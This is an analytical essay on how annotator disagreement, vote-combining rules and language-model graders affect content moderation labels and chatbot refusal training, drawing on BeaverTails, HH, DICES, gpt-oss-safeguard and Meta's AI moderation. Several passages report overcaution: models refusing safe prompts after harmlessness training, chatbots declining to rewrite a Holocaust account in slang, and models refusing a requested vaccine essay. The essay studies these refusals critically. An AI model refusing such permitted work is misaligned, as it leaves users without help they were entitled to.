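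A model may learn some parts of a policy only through the decisions of people who have read it. In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Facebook, now Meta, to check its training data for errors after the company had misplaced a piece of internal guidance. Facebook (2021) replied that moderators decide by answering a series of guiding questions, and that their answers help train its automated systems. The misplaced guidance was part of a fuller set of details and examples rather than the questions. Facebook said this set did not directly contribute to automated enforcement, so it took no further action.

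That reply overlooks that Facebook also said the fuller guidance makes moderators' decisions more accurate. If so, moderators who lacked it presumably answered some of the guiding questions wrongly, and the systems could learn from those answers. Similarly, a chatbot trained on labels learns that people called an answer unsafe, but not which clause of the policy they had in mind or how much they hesitated.

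### Combining the votes

Suppose 60% of a large pool of reviewers would call an answer about sleeping pills unsafe, and three of them, picked at random, vote on it. If the "unsafe" label requires all three votes, the answer gets it 21.6% of the time (0.6³). If the label requires a majority, the answer gets it 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If one vote is enough, the figure is 93.6% (1 − 0.4³).

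| Reviewers who would say "unsafe" | All three must agree | Majority decides | One vote is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

A content policy tells reviewers what counts as harmful, but usually not how many of them must see harm in an item before the developer treats it as harmful. Whoever prepares the training data sets that number, so the same policy and reviewers can produce different training data. The choice helps determine how cautious the model becomes.

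The top row matters most for needless refusals. Out of 10,000 ordinary answers that one reviewer in ten would flag, about 10 get an "unsafe" label if all three reviewers must agree, 280 if a majority decides, and 2,710 if one vote is enough. A developer might reasonably accept the 2,710 false alarms for child abuse, where missing a violation does serious harm, but not for questions about medicine.

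Majority voting also does little to make labels consistent when reviewers are closely divided. If 60% of reviewers would call an item unsafe, two identical copies of it get opposite labels 46% of the time under a majority of three (2 × 0.648 × 0.352), compared with 48% when a single reviewer decides. With 11 reviewers, the figure is still 37%. It falls to 12% if one "unsafe" vote out of three is enough to label an item unsafe, but only because nearly every such item then gets that label.

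A single reviewer's label can also depend on a rule for combining judgments. In BeaverTails, a pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories. If a worker wrongly saw a risk in each category 2% of the time, and these errors were independent, about a quarter of harmless pairs would be labeled "unsafe" (1 − 0.98¹⁴). Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure. But under this rule, adding categories to a policy gives reviewers more chances to find harm, even if the existing categories stay the same.

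### Errors that average out and readings that don't

More data can correct random mistakes. If each reviewer misjudges 5% of items and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three reviewers is wrong on about 0.7%. The remaining errors follow no pattern, so a model that sees many similar requests will mostly learn the correct label. It may not learn the correct label for a rare type of request, since two or three examples are too few for the errors to cancel out.

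When reviewers share a reading of the policy, it affects the labels consistently. Suppose a third of reviewers believe that any answer about doses is unsafe. Majority votes of three reviewers will then label about 26% of these answers unsafe in each batch. Because these labels correlate with something in the text, such as the mention of a dose, the model can learn the pattern. If most reviewers hold this reading, perhaps because a trainer taught it to them, the model will learn it as though it were the policy. Raters who consider it unsafe for a chatbot to deflect an offensive remark, as some did in DICES, could similarly teach it to challenge users more often.

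*Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) reports figures that help separate annotators' own inconsistency from lasting differences between them. Annotators with written guidelines labelled Slovenian tweets as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. They disagreed with another annotator on 21% of labels and with their own earlier label on 12%. By the same rough reasoning applied earlier to bilingual crowd workers, individual inconsistency accounts for a little over half of the disagreement between people. Collecting more labels could average out that inconsistency, but not the lasting differences that make up the rest.

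*BabelSafe* (2026) is a multilingual safety benchmark whose reference labels came from a language model. Ten people then judged whether each item violated the relevant rule. On chatbot responses, individual people matched the reference label 72.6% of the time, and the majority of ten matched it 82.7% of the time, with ties counted as failures. If each person had an independent 72.6% chance of matching on every response, the majority would have matched on about 89%. This rough comparison suggests that people tended to disagree with the label on the same responses. Collecting more votes on those responses wouldn't bring people closer to the label, and the label may have been wrong.

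### Majority labels, adjudication, soft labels and juries

A majority label is simple to use, but it doesn't record how close the vote was, so a six-to-five vote and an eleven-to-zero vote produce the same training example.

Adjudication by discussion or by a further reviewer, as in the Twitter audit, can correct slips. Having the same person decide similar cases also makes labels more consistent, but if that person misreads the policy, the error will recur across those cases.

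A soft label records the proportion of reviewers who chose each verdict, so if 60% of reviewers marked an answer about sleeping pills unsafe, it would count as 60% unsafe. A developer can get a similar effect by training the model on the same item several times with conflicting labels. The larger version of BeaverTails appears to allow this, since it has 333,963 labelled entries but only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs.

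Kralj Novak and colleagues kept annotators' conflicting labels when they trained hate speech models on Slovenian tweets and on English and Italian YouTube comments. On new items, the models agreed with annotators about as well as annotators agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.57 and 0.60 for models and annotators, and about 0.60 among annotators. The conflicting labels evidently didn't stop the models from learning. But the researchers didn't train comparison models on majority labels, so the study doesn't show that keeping conflicting labels works better.

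In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and their ratings on a five-point scale differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers compared five ways of combining the toxicity ratings by training seven language models on each version of the data and measuring how toxic the models' responses became.

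| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with complete agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking the majority. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. They trained the same models on different versions of the same ratings, so the experiment shows that the method of combining ratings affected the models. Their explanation is less certain because the versions also differed in size. There were 5,475 separate toxicity ratings, but requiring complete agreement would leave only about 260 pairs.

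Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because it also produces at most one rating per pair, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging may help by cancelling out random errors. It also gives a usable result when three people choose 2, 3 and 5 and there is no majority. The advantage over majority voting may therefore have little to do with preserving minority views. The raters were also giving their own ratings rather than applying a platform's policy, and the researchers measured toxicity, not refusals. A model can become less toxic by answering more politely, without refusing more often.

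Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts how individual annotators would label an item. The developer then chooses whose predicted verdicts count, which makes that choice explicit. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would call an answer unsafe. A jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second would cast about seven "unsafe" votes, and reversing those numbers would reduce the total to about five. Under majority voting, the jury's composition would usually decide the outcome. Ali and colleagues cite the method as a way to recover minority viewpoints that majority voting loses, but did not include it in their experiment.

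In the DICES dataset, most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding those rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would protect people who see a harm that others miss, but it would probably also make a model trained on the resulting labels more cautious. It couldn't help a group that thinks the majority flags too much, because the added rules can only change "safe" to "unsafe".

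### How a narrow split can become a firm refusal

Keeping a 60–40 split in the data does not mean that the chatbot's behaviour will reflect it. In a common form of preference training, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out, the reward model assumes that

probability of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of reviewers prefer refusing to answering, the reward model should learn a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty and the only possible replies are one refusal and one answer, the theoretical optimum is

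new odds of refusing = old odds × (share who prefer refusing / share who prefer answering)^(1/λ)

With λ at 0.1, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, about 58. A chatbot that was equally likely to refuse or answer before training would refuse about 98% of the time afterwards. If 55% of reviewers preferred refusing, the chatbot would refuse 88% of the time, and if 45% did, 12%. The mix of reviewers could therefore affect the chatbot much more than it affects the split.

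Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, and chatbots have far more than two possible replies. The calculation still shows why soft labels are easier to use in a filter than in a chatbot. A filter can report a 60% chance that an answer is unsafe and let the developer set the threshold, but a chatbot has to choose a reply.

A developer could instead try to make the chatbot's replies match the spread of human views. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have attempted this. Matching that spread seems a poor goal for refusals, at least when the developer has one policy. A chatbot that refused the question about sleeping pills 60% of the time would reflect the reviewers accurately, but users who asked the same question would be answered or refused by chance.

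### Would other people have labelled BeaverTails differently?

The smaller version of BeaverTails contains 30,207 pairs of questions and answers, each labelled by a single crowdworker. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. Applying those rates to the whole dataset, they estimate that roughly 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled it. They add that the number is probably higher with human labellers, because earlier work found that language models disagree with each other less than people do on safety tasks.

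This argument has two weak steps. Drugs and weapons fall under only one of the dataset's 14 categories, and disagreement may be more or less common in the others. The claim about people relies on two cited works, one of which, judging by its title, is about sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm, not safety.

BeaverTails offers a better test of the estimate because different workers labelled the same pairs in its larger version. Ji and colleagues report that these workers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. If they would disagree at the same rate on the smaller version, about 18% of its labels, or roughly 5,500, would differ. That is near the top of the estimated range, so the estimate seems about right for people. However, workers from the same team may agree more than strangers would, since they shared guidelines and, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, similar cultural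 backgrounds. A different team could well change more than 6,000 labels.

Disagreement about preferences was much greater. Workers agreed on which answer was more harmless only 60.91% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. If that rate applies to the smaller version, relabelling could reverse almost 12,000 of its 30,144 harmlessness comparisons. An estimate based only on safety labels leaves out this disagreement, although models are also trained on preferences.

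Changing 18% of the labels would not necessarily change 18% of a model's refusals. If workers had made random mistakes in both directions, a model trained on the new labels might behave much like the old one. If the new workers read the categories more strictly, many labels would change from "safe" to "unsafe", and the model would probably refuse more. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

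### Annotators' discretion

Buyl and colleagues examine a different kind of departure, in which annotators prefer an answer that no stated principle supports. They studied two preference datasets, the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and asked GPT-4o which of two answers each principle favored, if either. They then sorted the pairs of answers into three groups:

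- Consensus: at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- Conflict: some principles favor one answer and some favor the other.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of response pairs, so annotators had to use discretion to choose the better answer. When there was consensus among the principles, the human label opposed it in 28.9% of cases in HH, and in PKU-SafeRLHF in 14% of cases for both safety and general preference and 20% for helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call labels that oppose the consensus "arbitrary".

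That term is too strong, because the researchers chose the principles and the annotators were not necessarily breaking any instruction. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about harm. A "consensus" can also mean that one principle favors an answer and the other 20 favor neither. If "be helpful" is the only principle that favors an answer, an annotator who was asked only about harm may properly choose the other answer. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle implies.

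The results for trained models are more relevant to refusals. Reward models that the researchers trained on the human preferences disagreed with the consensus in 22–23% of cases in HH and about 13% in PKU-SafeRLHF, somewhat less often than people did. If people's departures from the consensus were random errors, good reward models should have averaged most of them out. The similar rates suggest that the models learned systematic patterns from the annotators, but they don't prove it, because a reward model can also disagree with the consensus when it is inaccurate, and the rates don't show whether models and people disagreed with it on the same pairs.

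Stronger evidence comes from how annotators and models resolved conflicts between principles. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each was favored over another, then calculated the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about 50% of pairs. The reward models' rankings disagreed with the human ones on only 14–21%, which suggests that the models had learned many of the annotators' priorities.

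Language models trained with those reward models followed the human ranking much less closely than the reward models did. On HH, the distance was 71% for a trained version of Llama-3 and 44% for one of Mistral. Given the margin of error, neither was better than before training. The researchers measured this by asking each model to choose between two written answers. Llama-3 went against the principles' consensus in about two thirds of HH cases, worse than guessing, so it may have been bad at the task. A model that compares answers badly might still refuse when its reward model favors refusal, but the experiment did not test that.

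### Disagreement and needless refusals

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that preference data can cause needless refusals. They trained three small, older language models on either the full HH dataset or only its helpfulness portion, then tested them on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe requests that can look unsafe.

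| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

Because the models and the training method were the same, the harmlessness data almost certainly caused the increase. Disagreement between annotators may be why, since they had no definition of harm and interpreted it very differently when they wrote prompts. Some asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. But the experiment didn't vary how much annotators disagreed, so it can't show that disagreement caused any of the refusals.

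Models may learn to refuse unhelpfully even when annotators agree. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that annotators had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were good refusals or helpful explanations of a harm. Another 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative, and 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a request for more information. Most annotators would probably prefer nonsense to abuse, which is sensible, but a model trained on enough such choices may learn to apologise and say that it doesn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from GPT-2 large after training on the full data, but in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness portion.

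Such replies also make refusals hard to count. Chehbouni and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals they counted may have been confusion. Using a language model to identify refusals may not solve this. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a model had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. The mistakes were concentrated in a few chatbots that tended to give long, hedged replies, so a comparison of refusal rates between chatbots could be badly wrong.

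Needless refusals can also arise when every label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small model during safety training and found that learning to refuse toxic prompts also affected prompts that merely looked toxic, because the model processed the two similarly. Early in training, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes needless refusals to harmless phrases that appear in harmful training examples. Models trained with 248 added harmless examples containing such phrases refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with about 22,000 general ones. A developer would still need to supply examples like these even if its reviewers were perfectly consistent.

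The link from label disagreement to refusals is plausible but mostly inferred. Chehbouni and colleagues show that harmlessness preferences can cause needless refusals, and Ali and colleagues show that the way researchers combine ratings can change a model's toxicity. None of these experiments changed the combining rule and then counted refusals. A direct test would collect several verdicts on each item and train otherwise identical models on labels that require one vote, a majority or complete agreement. Giving those models new safe requests, including reworded versions of the same request, would show whether the rule affects how often and how consistently they refuse.

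## Language models as reviewers

A developer who relies on human labels has to collect new ones whenever the policy changes. The alternative is a model grader, a language model that is given the written policy and grades each item against it. Platforms use such models to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to score chatbot answers during training.

### From labelled examples to a written policy

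An ordinary classifier learns a policy from examples that people have labelled. Gathering enough examples takes time and money, and changing the policy means retraining the classifier, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. With the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which the company released in October 2025, a developer instead supplies the policy along with the post, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A platform that decided to protect migrants could add them to its policy and apply the new version immediately.

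Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI first built the approach for its own use. OpenAI now lets anyone download and modify the gpt-oss-safeguard models. The wording of the policy still matters, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises on how to write a policy for the model and how long to make it.

In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger model was accurate in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%. The test was strict, because the models received several policies at once and a case counted as correct only if the verdicts matched the reference labels for all of them. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get only 48% of cases right (0.93¹⁰).

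In refusal training, the grader reads the developer's behaviour specification, a user's request and the chatbot's answer, then scores the answer. Language models now supply much of the training signal, according to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). If people would split 60–40 over an answer about sleeping pills, a developer who collects their verdicts can see the split and decide what to do with it. A single grader that always reads the specification the same way gives the same verdict every time, so the disagreement is lost before training starts.

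### One reading, repeated

Suppose 1,000 users post "They are a plague on this town" above the photo of the migrant shelter, and the platform's rule still mentions only nationality and religion. In the earlier illustration, about 51% of reviewers found a violation, so if one person judges each copy, about 512 copies will come down and 488 will stay up. If a language model reviews them instead, and it interprets "they" as the people in the shelter, classifies "plague" as dehumanising and treats "migrant" as a stand-in for the migrants' nationalities, it will remove all 1,000. A model that interprets "nationality" literally would leave all 1,000 up.

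Either model treats users more equally than the human reviewers did, which is a benefit. But the rule still has no provision on migrants, and nobody at the platform has decided whether to protect them. The platform could have discovered this gap by giving the same post to two human reviewers, but asking the same model twice would not reveal it.

Replacing the model could reverse all 1,000 verdicts without anyone editing the policy. Meta may face a version of this problem. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which relays the Financial Times, Meta is said to have used Google's Gemini for moderation and has told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The article adds that the models learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals. If most of those people assumed that "nationality" covers migrants, a model could learn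 that assumption, and the people who happened to handle the appeals would have settled a policy question.

A model's self-consistency can also result from its settings. Majumdar and colleagues set their models' "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero to make their results repeatable. At that setting, a model that assigns nearly equal probability to two verdicts on the plague post will usually give the same one every time. When human reviewers contradict themselves between Monday and Thursday, their inconsistency at least suggests that the post is difficult.

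### Instructions or examples

A platform can convey its policy to a model through instructions or through examples of earlier decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. The instructions consisted of definitions of each label, the principles behind the policy and detailed rules with exceptions. The examples were ten posts Bluesky had already moderated under each label, plus ten safe posts.

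The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| On 1,000 random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
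| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues correctly conclude that the best results from each method are nearly identical, at 0.60 and 0.59, but the comparison is based on very few violations. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 24, slightly below the about 27 in the full sample. If the total was 24, Gemini found 16 violations with either method and wrongly flagged 13 posts with instructions and 14 with examples, a difference of one post.

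A model's strictness can also change while its F1 score stays about the same. GPT-5.6 scored almost the same with both methods, but with examples it found about 21 of the 24 violations instead of 14, and it wrongly flagged nearly twice as many acceptable posts. Users would notice the difference even though the platform's policy stayed the same.

More detailed instructions helped the models more reliably than they have helped people. Compared with bare label definitions, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish its rules for human moderators, so the researchers used those of Hive, a service that automates some of Bluesky's labels. The reference labels came from three researchers, and the models might have agreed more or less closely with Bluesky's own staff.

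A model built to accept any policy won't necessarily apply one well. Shieldstral, a safety model with the same purpose as gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 34% of the random posts when given Bluesky's policy, and only 7% of the flagged posts were violations. The general-purpose model it is based on flagged 10% of the random posts. Majumdar and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text.

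### Two models with the same rules

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label when both had Bluesky's full policy. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of it. Qwen often labelled a post safe that Gemma had labelled rude. In these cases, Gemma mainly cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The models cited these rules when asked to justify their verdicts, so the rules may not be what produced the verdicts.

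Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, with the option of choosing both or neither. Their kappa was 0.27, and they agreed only 40% of the time on posts that one model labeled rude and the other labeled safe. Since the people who wrote the reference labels couldn't agree on which decision was better, it would be hard to call either model's decision a mistake.

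A model's verdicts might also depend on how the rule is worded. Majumdar and colleagues report that 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when they varied the amount of detail in the instructions. If the same rate held on the random posts, at least 40 verdicts in 1,000 would change, which is more than the number of violations. Varying the detail also added or removed information, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the policy said the same thing in other words. To test that, researchers would have to paraphrase both the rule and the post without changing their meaning. A model that removes "They are a plague on this town" but leaves up "This town is plagued by them" may be responding to the wording more than to the rule.

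### Three graders and OpenAI's specification

While looking for requests on which a behaviour specification gives models too little guidance, Zhang and colleagues measured how well model graders agree.

1. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests in which an answer must favor one value at the expense of the other. This produced more than 410,000 requests.
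2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus drew up a scale for each value, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose it to 6 for answers that strongly favor it, and the researchers used the scale to score all 12 answers.
3. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and treated 1.5 or more as high. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.
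4. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read OpenAI's full specification and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

| Pair of graders | Same verdict on 5,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Graders who flagged answers at these rates would agree about 52% of the time by chance, so Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers designed the requests to force trade-offs, so graders would probably agree more on ordinary conversations. On BeaverTails, for instance, any two models disagreed on only 10–20% of items.

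Zhang and colleagues write that no grader was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was stricter on average, however, finding a problem with 48.1% of the answers, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Together with the agreement rates, these figures imply that in about 23% of all 5,000 cases Claude objected to an answer that o3 accepted, and in about 10% o3 objected to an answer that Claude accepted. A developer who swapped one grader for the other would change both how many of the chatbot's answers were flagged and which ones.

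In one disputed case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined out of respect for the story. Gemini accepted the refusal, citing a passage in the specification that lets an assistant push back politely, as a conscientious employee would. Claude objected, citing another passage that allows users to have their own material transformed, even when it is sensitive. If these scores were used in training, Gemini's would encourage refusals of such requests and Claude's would discourage them.

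With several graders, the result again depends on how many must object. For the requests on which OpenAI's models diverged most, all five models gave a problematic answer 9.7% of the time if a majority of graders had to object, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. The specification and the answers were the same in both counts.

### Meta's 13% and its employees

In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that its newer AI systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" on average, and find 10% more actual violations. Employees told the newspaper that the systems misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Harrison Dupré, who relays both accounts, adds that some remaining teams have half or two thirds of their former staff, and that employees say users now find it harder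 to get wrong decisions corrected.

The figure depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the best clue, stating that the company compares a system's decisions with those of "our most experienced reviewers" before using it. The page doesn't mention the 13%, but if the same comparison produced it, a mistake is a decision that an experienced reviewer would not have made. The test could then show that a model agrees with experienced reviewers more often than less experienced reviewers do, but like the audits described earlier, it couldn't show that the experienced reviewers are right.

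A model's 13% advantage over human reviewers can depend on a small number of reference labels. Suppose the reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 posts and the model makes 870. If Meta reversed the reference labels on 65 posts where only the model had matched them, both would have 935 mistakes. Those 65 posts are 0.65% of the sample, and the share of borderline posts is probably larger than that under many policies.

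Meta's figures show that its labels can shift. In late 2025, its estimate of how often people on Instagram see nudity and sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and review procedures for the people who label the samples, so users were presumably seeing much the same content as before.

The employees' complaints are compatible with the 13%, because it is an average. Suppose reviewers used to make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 90% of posts are in English. If AI reduces mistakes by 20% in English and increases them by 50% in other languages, the total still falls by 13% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). The employees' accounts also don't establish that Meta is wrong. Staff hear about posts that users complain about, while correct decisions attract little attention, and people whose colleagues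 have lost their jobs to a system have reasons to dislike it.

Meta's most impressive examples are weak evidence about hate speech questions, such as whether a model should treat migrants as a nationality. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test in which language models were better than the company's existing software and human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Investigators can often establish whether an account belongs to the celebrity without interpreting a disputed clause. More recently, Meta claimed that AI caught over twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

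The Oversight Board's co-chairs were cautiously positive about the plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that it could reduce wrongful removals and spare people from some of the most disturbing material, if it meets its goals. It could spare people from that material regardless of who is right about the 13%.

### Testing a draft rule before people use it

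Language models may be more useful for finding ambiguity in a rule than for deciding the ambiguous cases. OpenAI's diagram of gpt-oss-safeguard includes a loop in which developers revise the policy after seeing the model's decisions. Such tests are quick. In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, Gemma judged about 49 posts a minute using Bluesky's full policy. At that rate, 10,000 posts would take about three and a half hours. An annotator in the Myanmar project described earlier, labelling 100 posts a day, would need 100 days.

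A platform could give its draft rule on nationality and religion to several models, run them on 10,000 posts, and read the posts they disagree on. If many of these were about migrants, the policy team would know it had left something out. The team could then try the rule with and without protection for migrants, see which posts each version removes, and choose one before training any reviewers. People are too slow to compare whole versions of a policy this way, and learning one version may influence how they read the next.

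Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that disagreement between models indicates real defects in the specification. All five OpenAI models gave a problematic answer to 9.7% of the requests on which they diverged most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they diverged least. When the researchers read examples, they found conflicting principles, such as one that requires the model to assume good intentions and another that restricts dangerous information. But a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that the specification is at fault, because a poorly trained model can also break a clear rule.

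The method can miss problems on which the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the specification, which tells models to present views across the spectrum of opinion. They suggest that the models were instead following its principle of factual accuracy. Someone looking only for diverging answers would have skipped this request. Similarly, about 40 matching verdicts on the Knin cartoon gave Meta no reason to look at it again.

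People should therefore judge some of the posts on which the models agree. If people disagree about the plague post while every model removes it, the draft still needs a clause about migrants.
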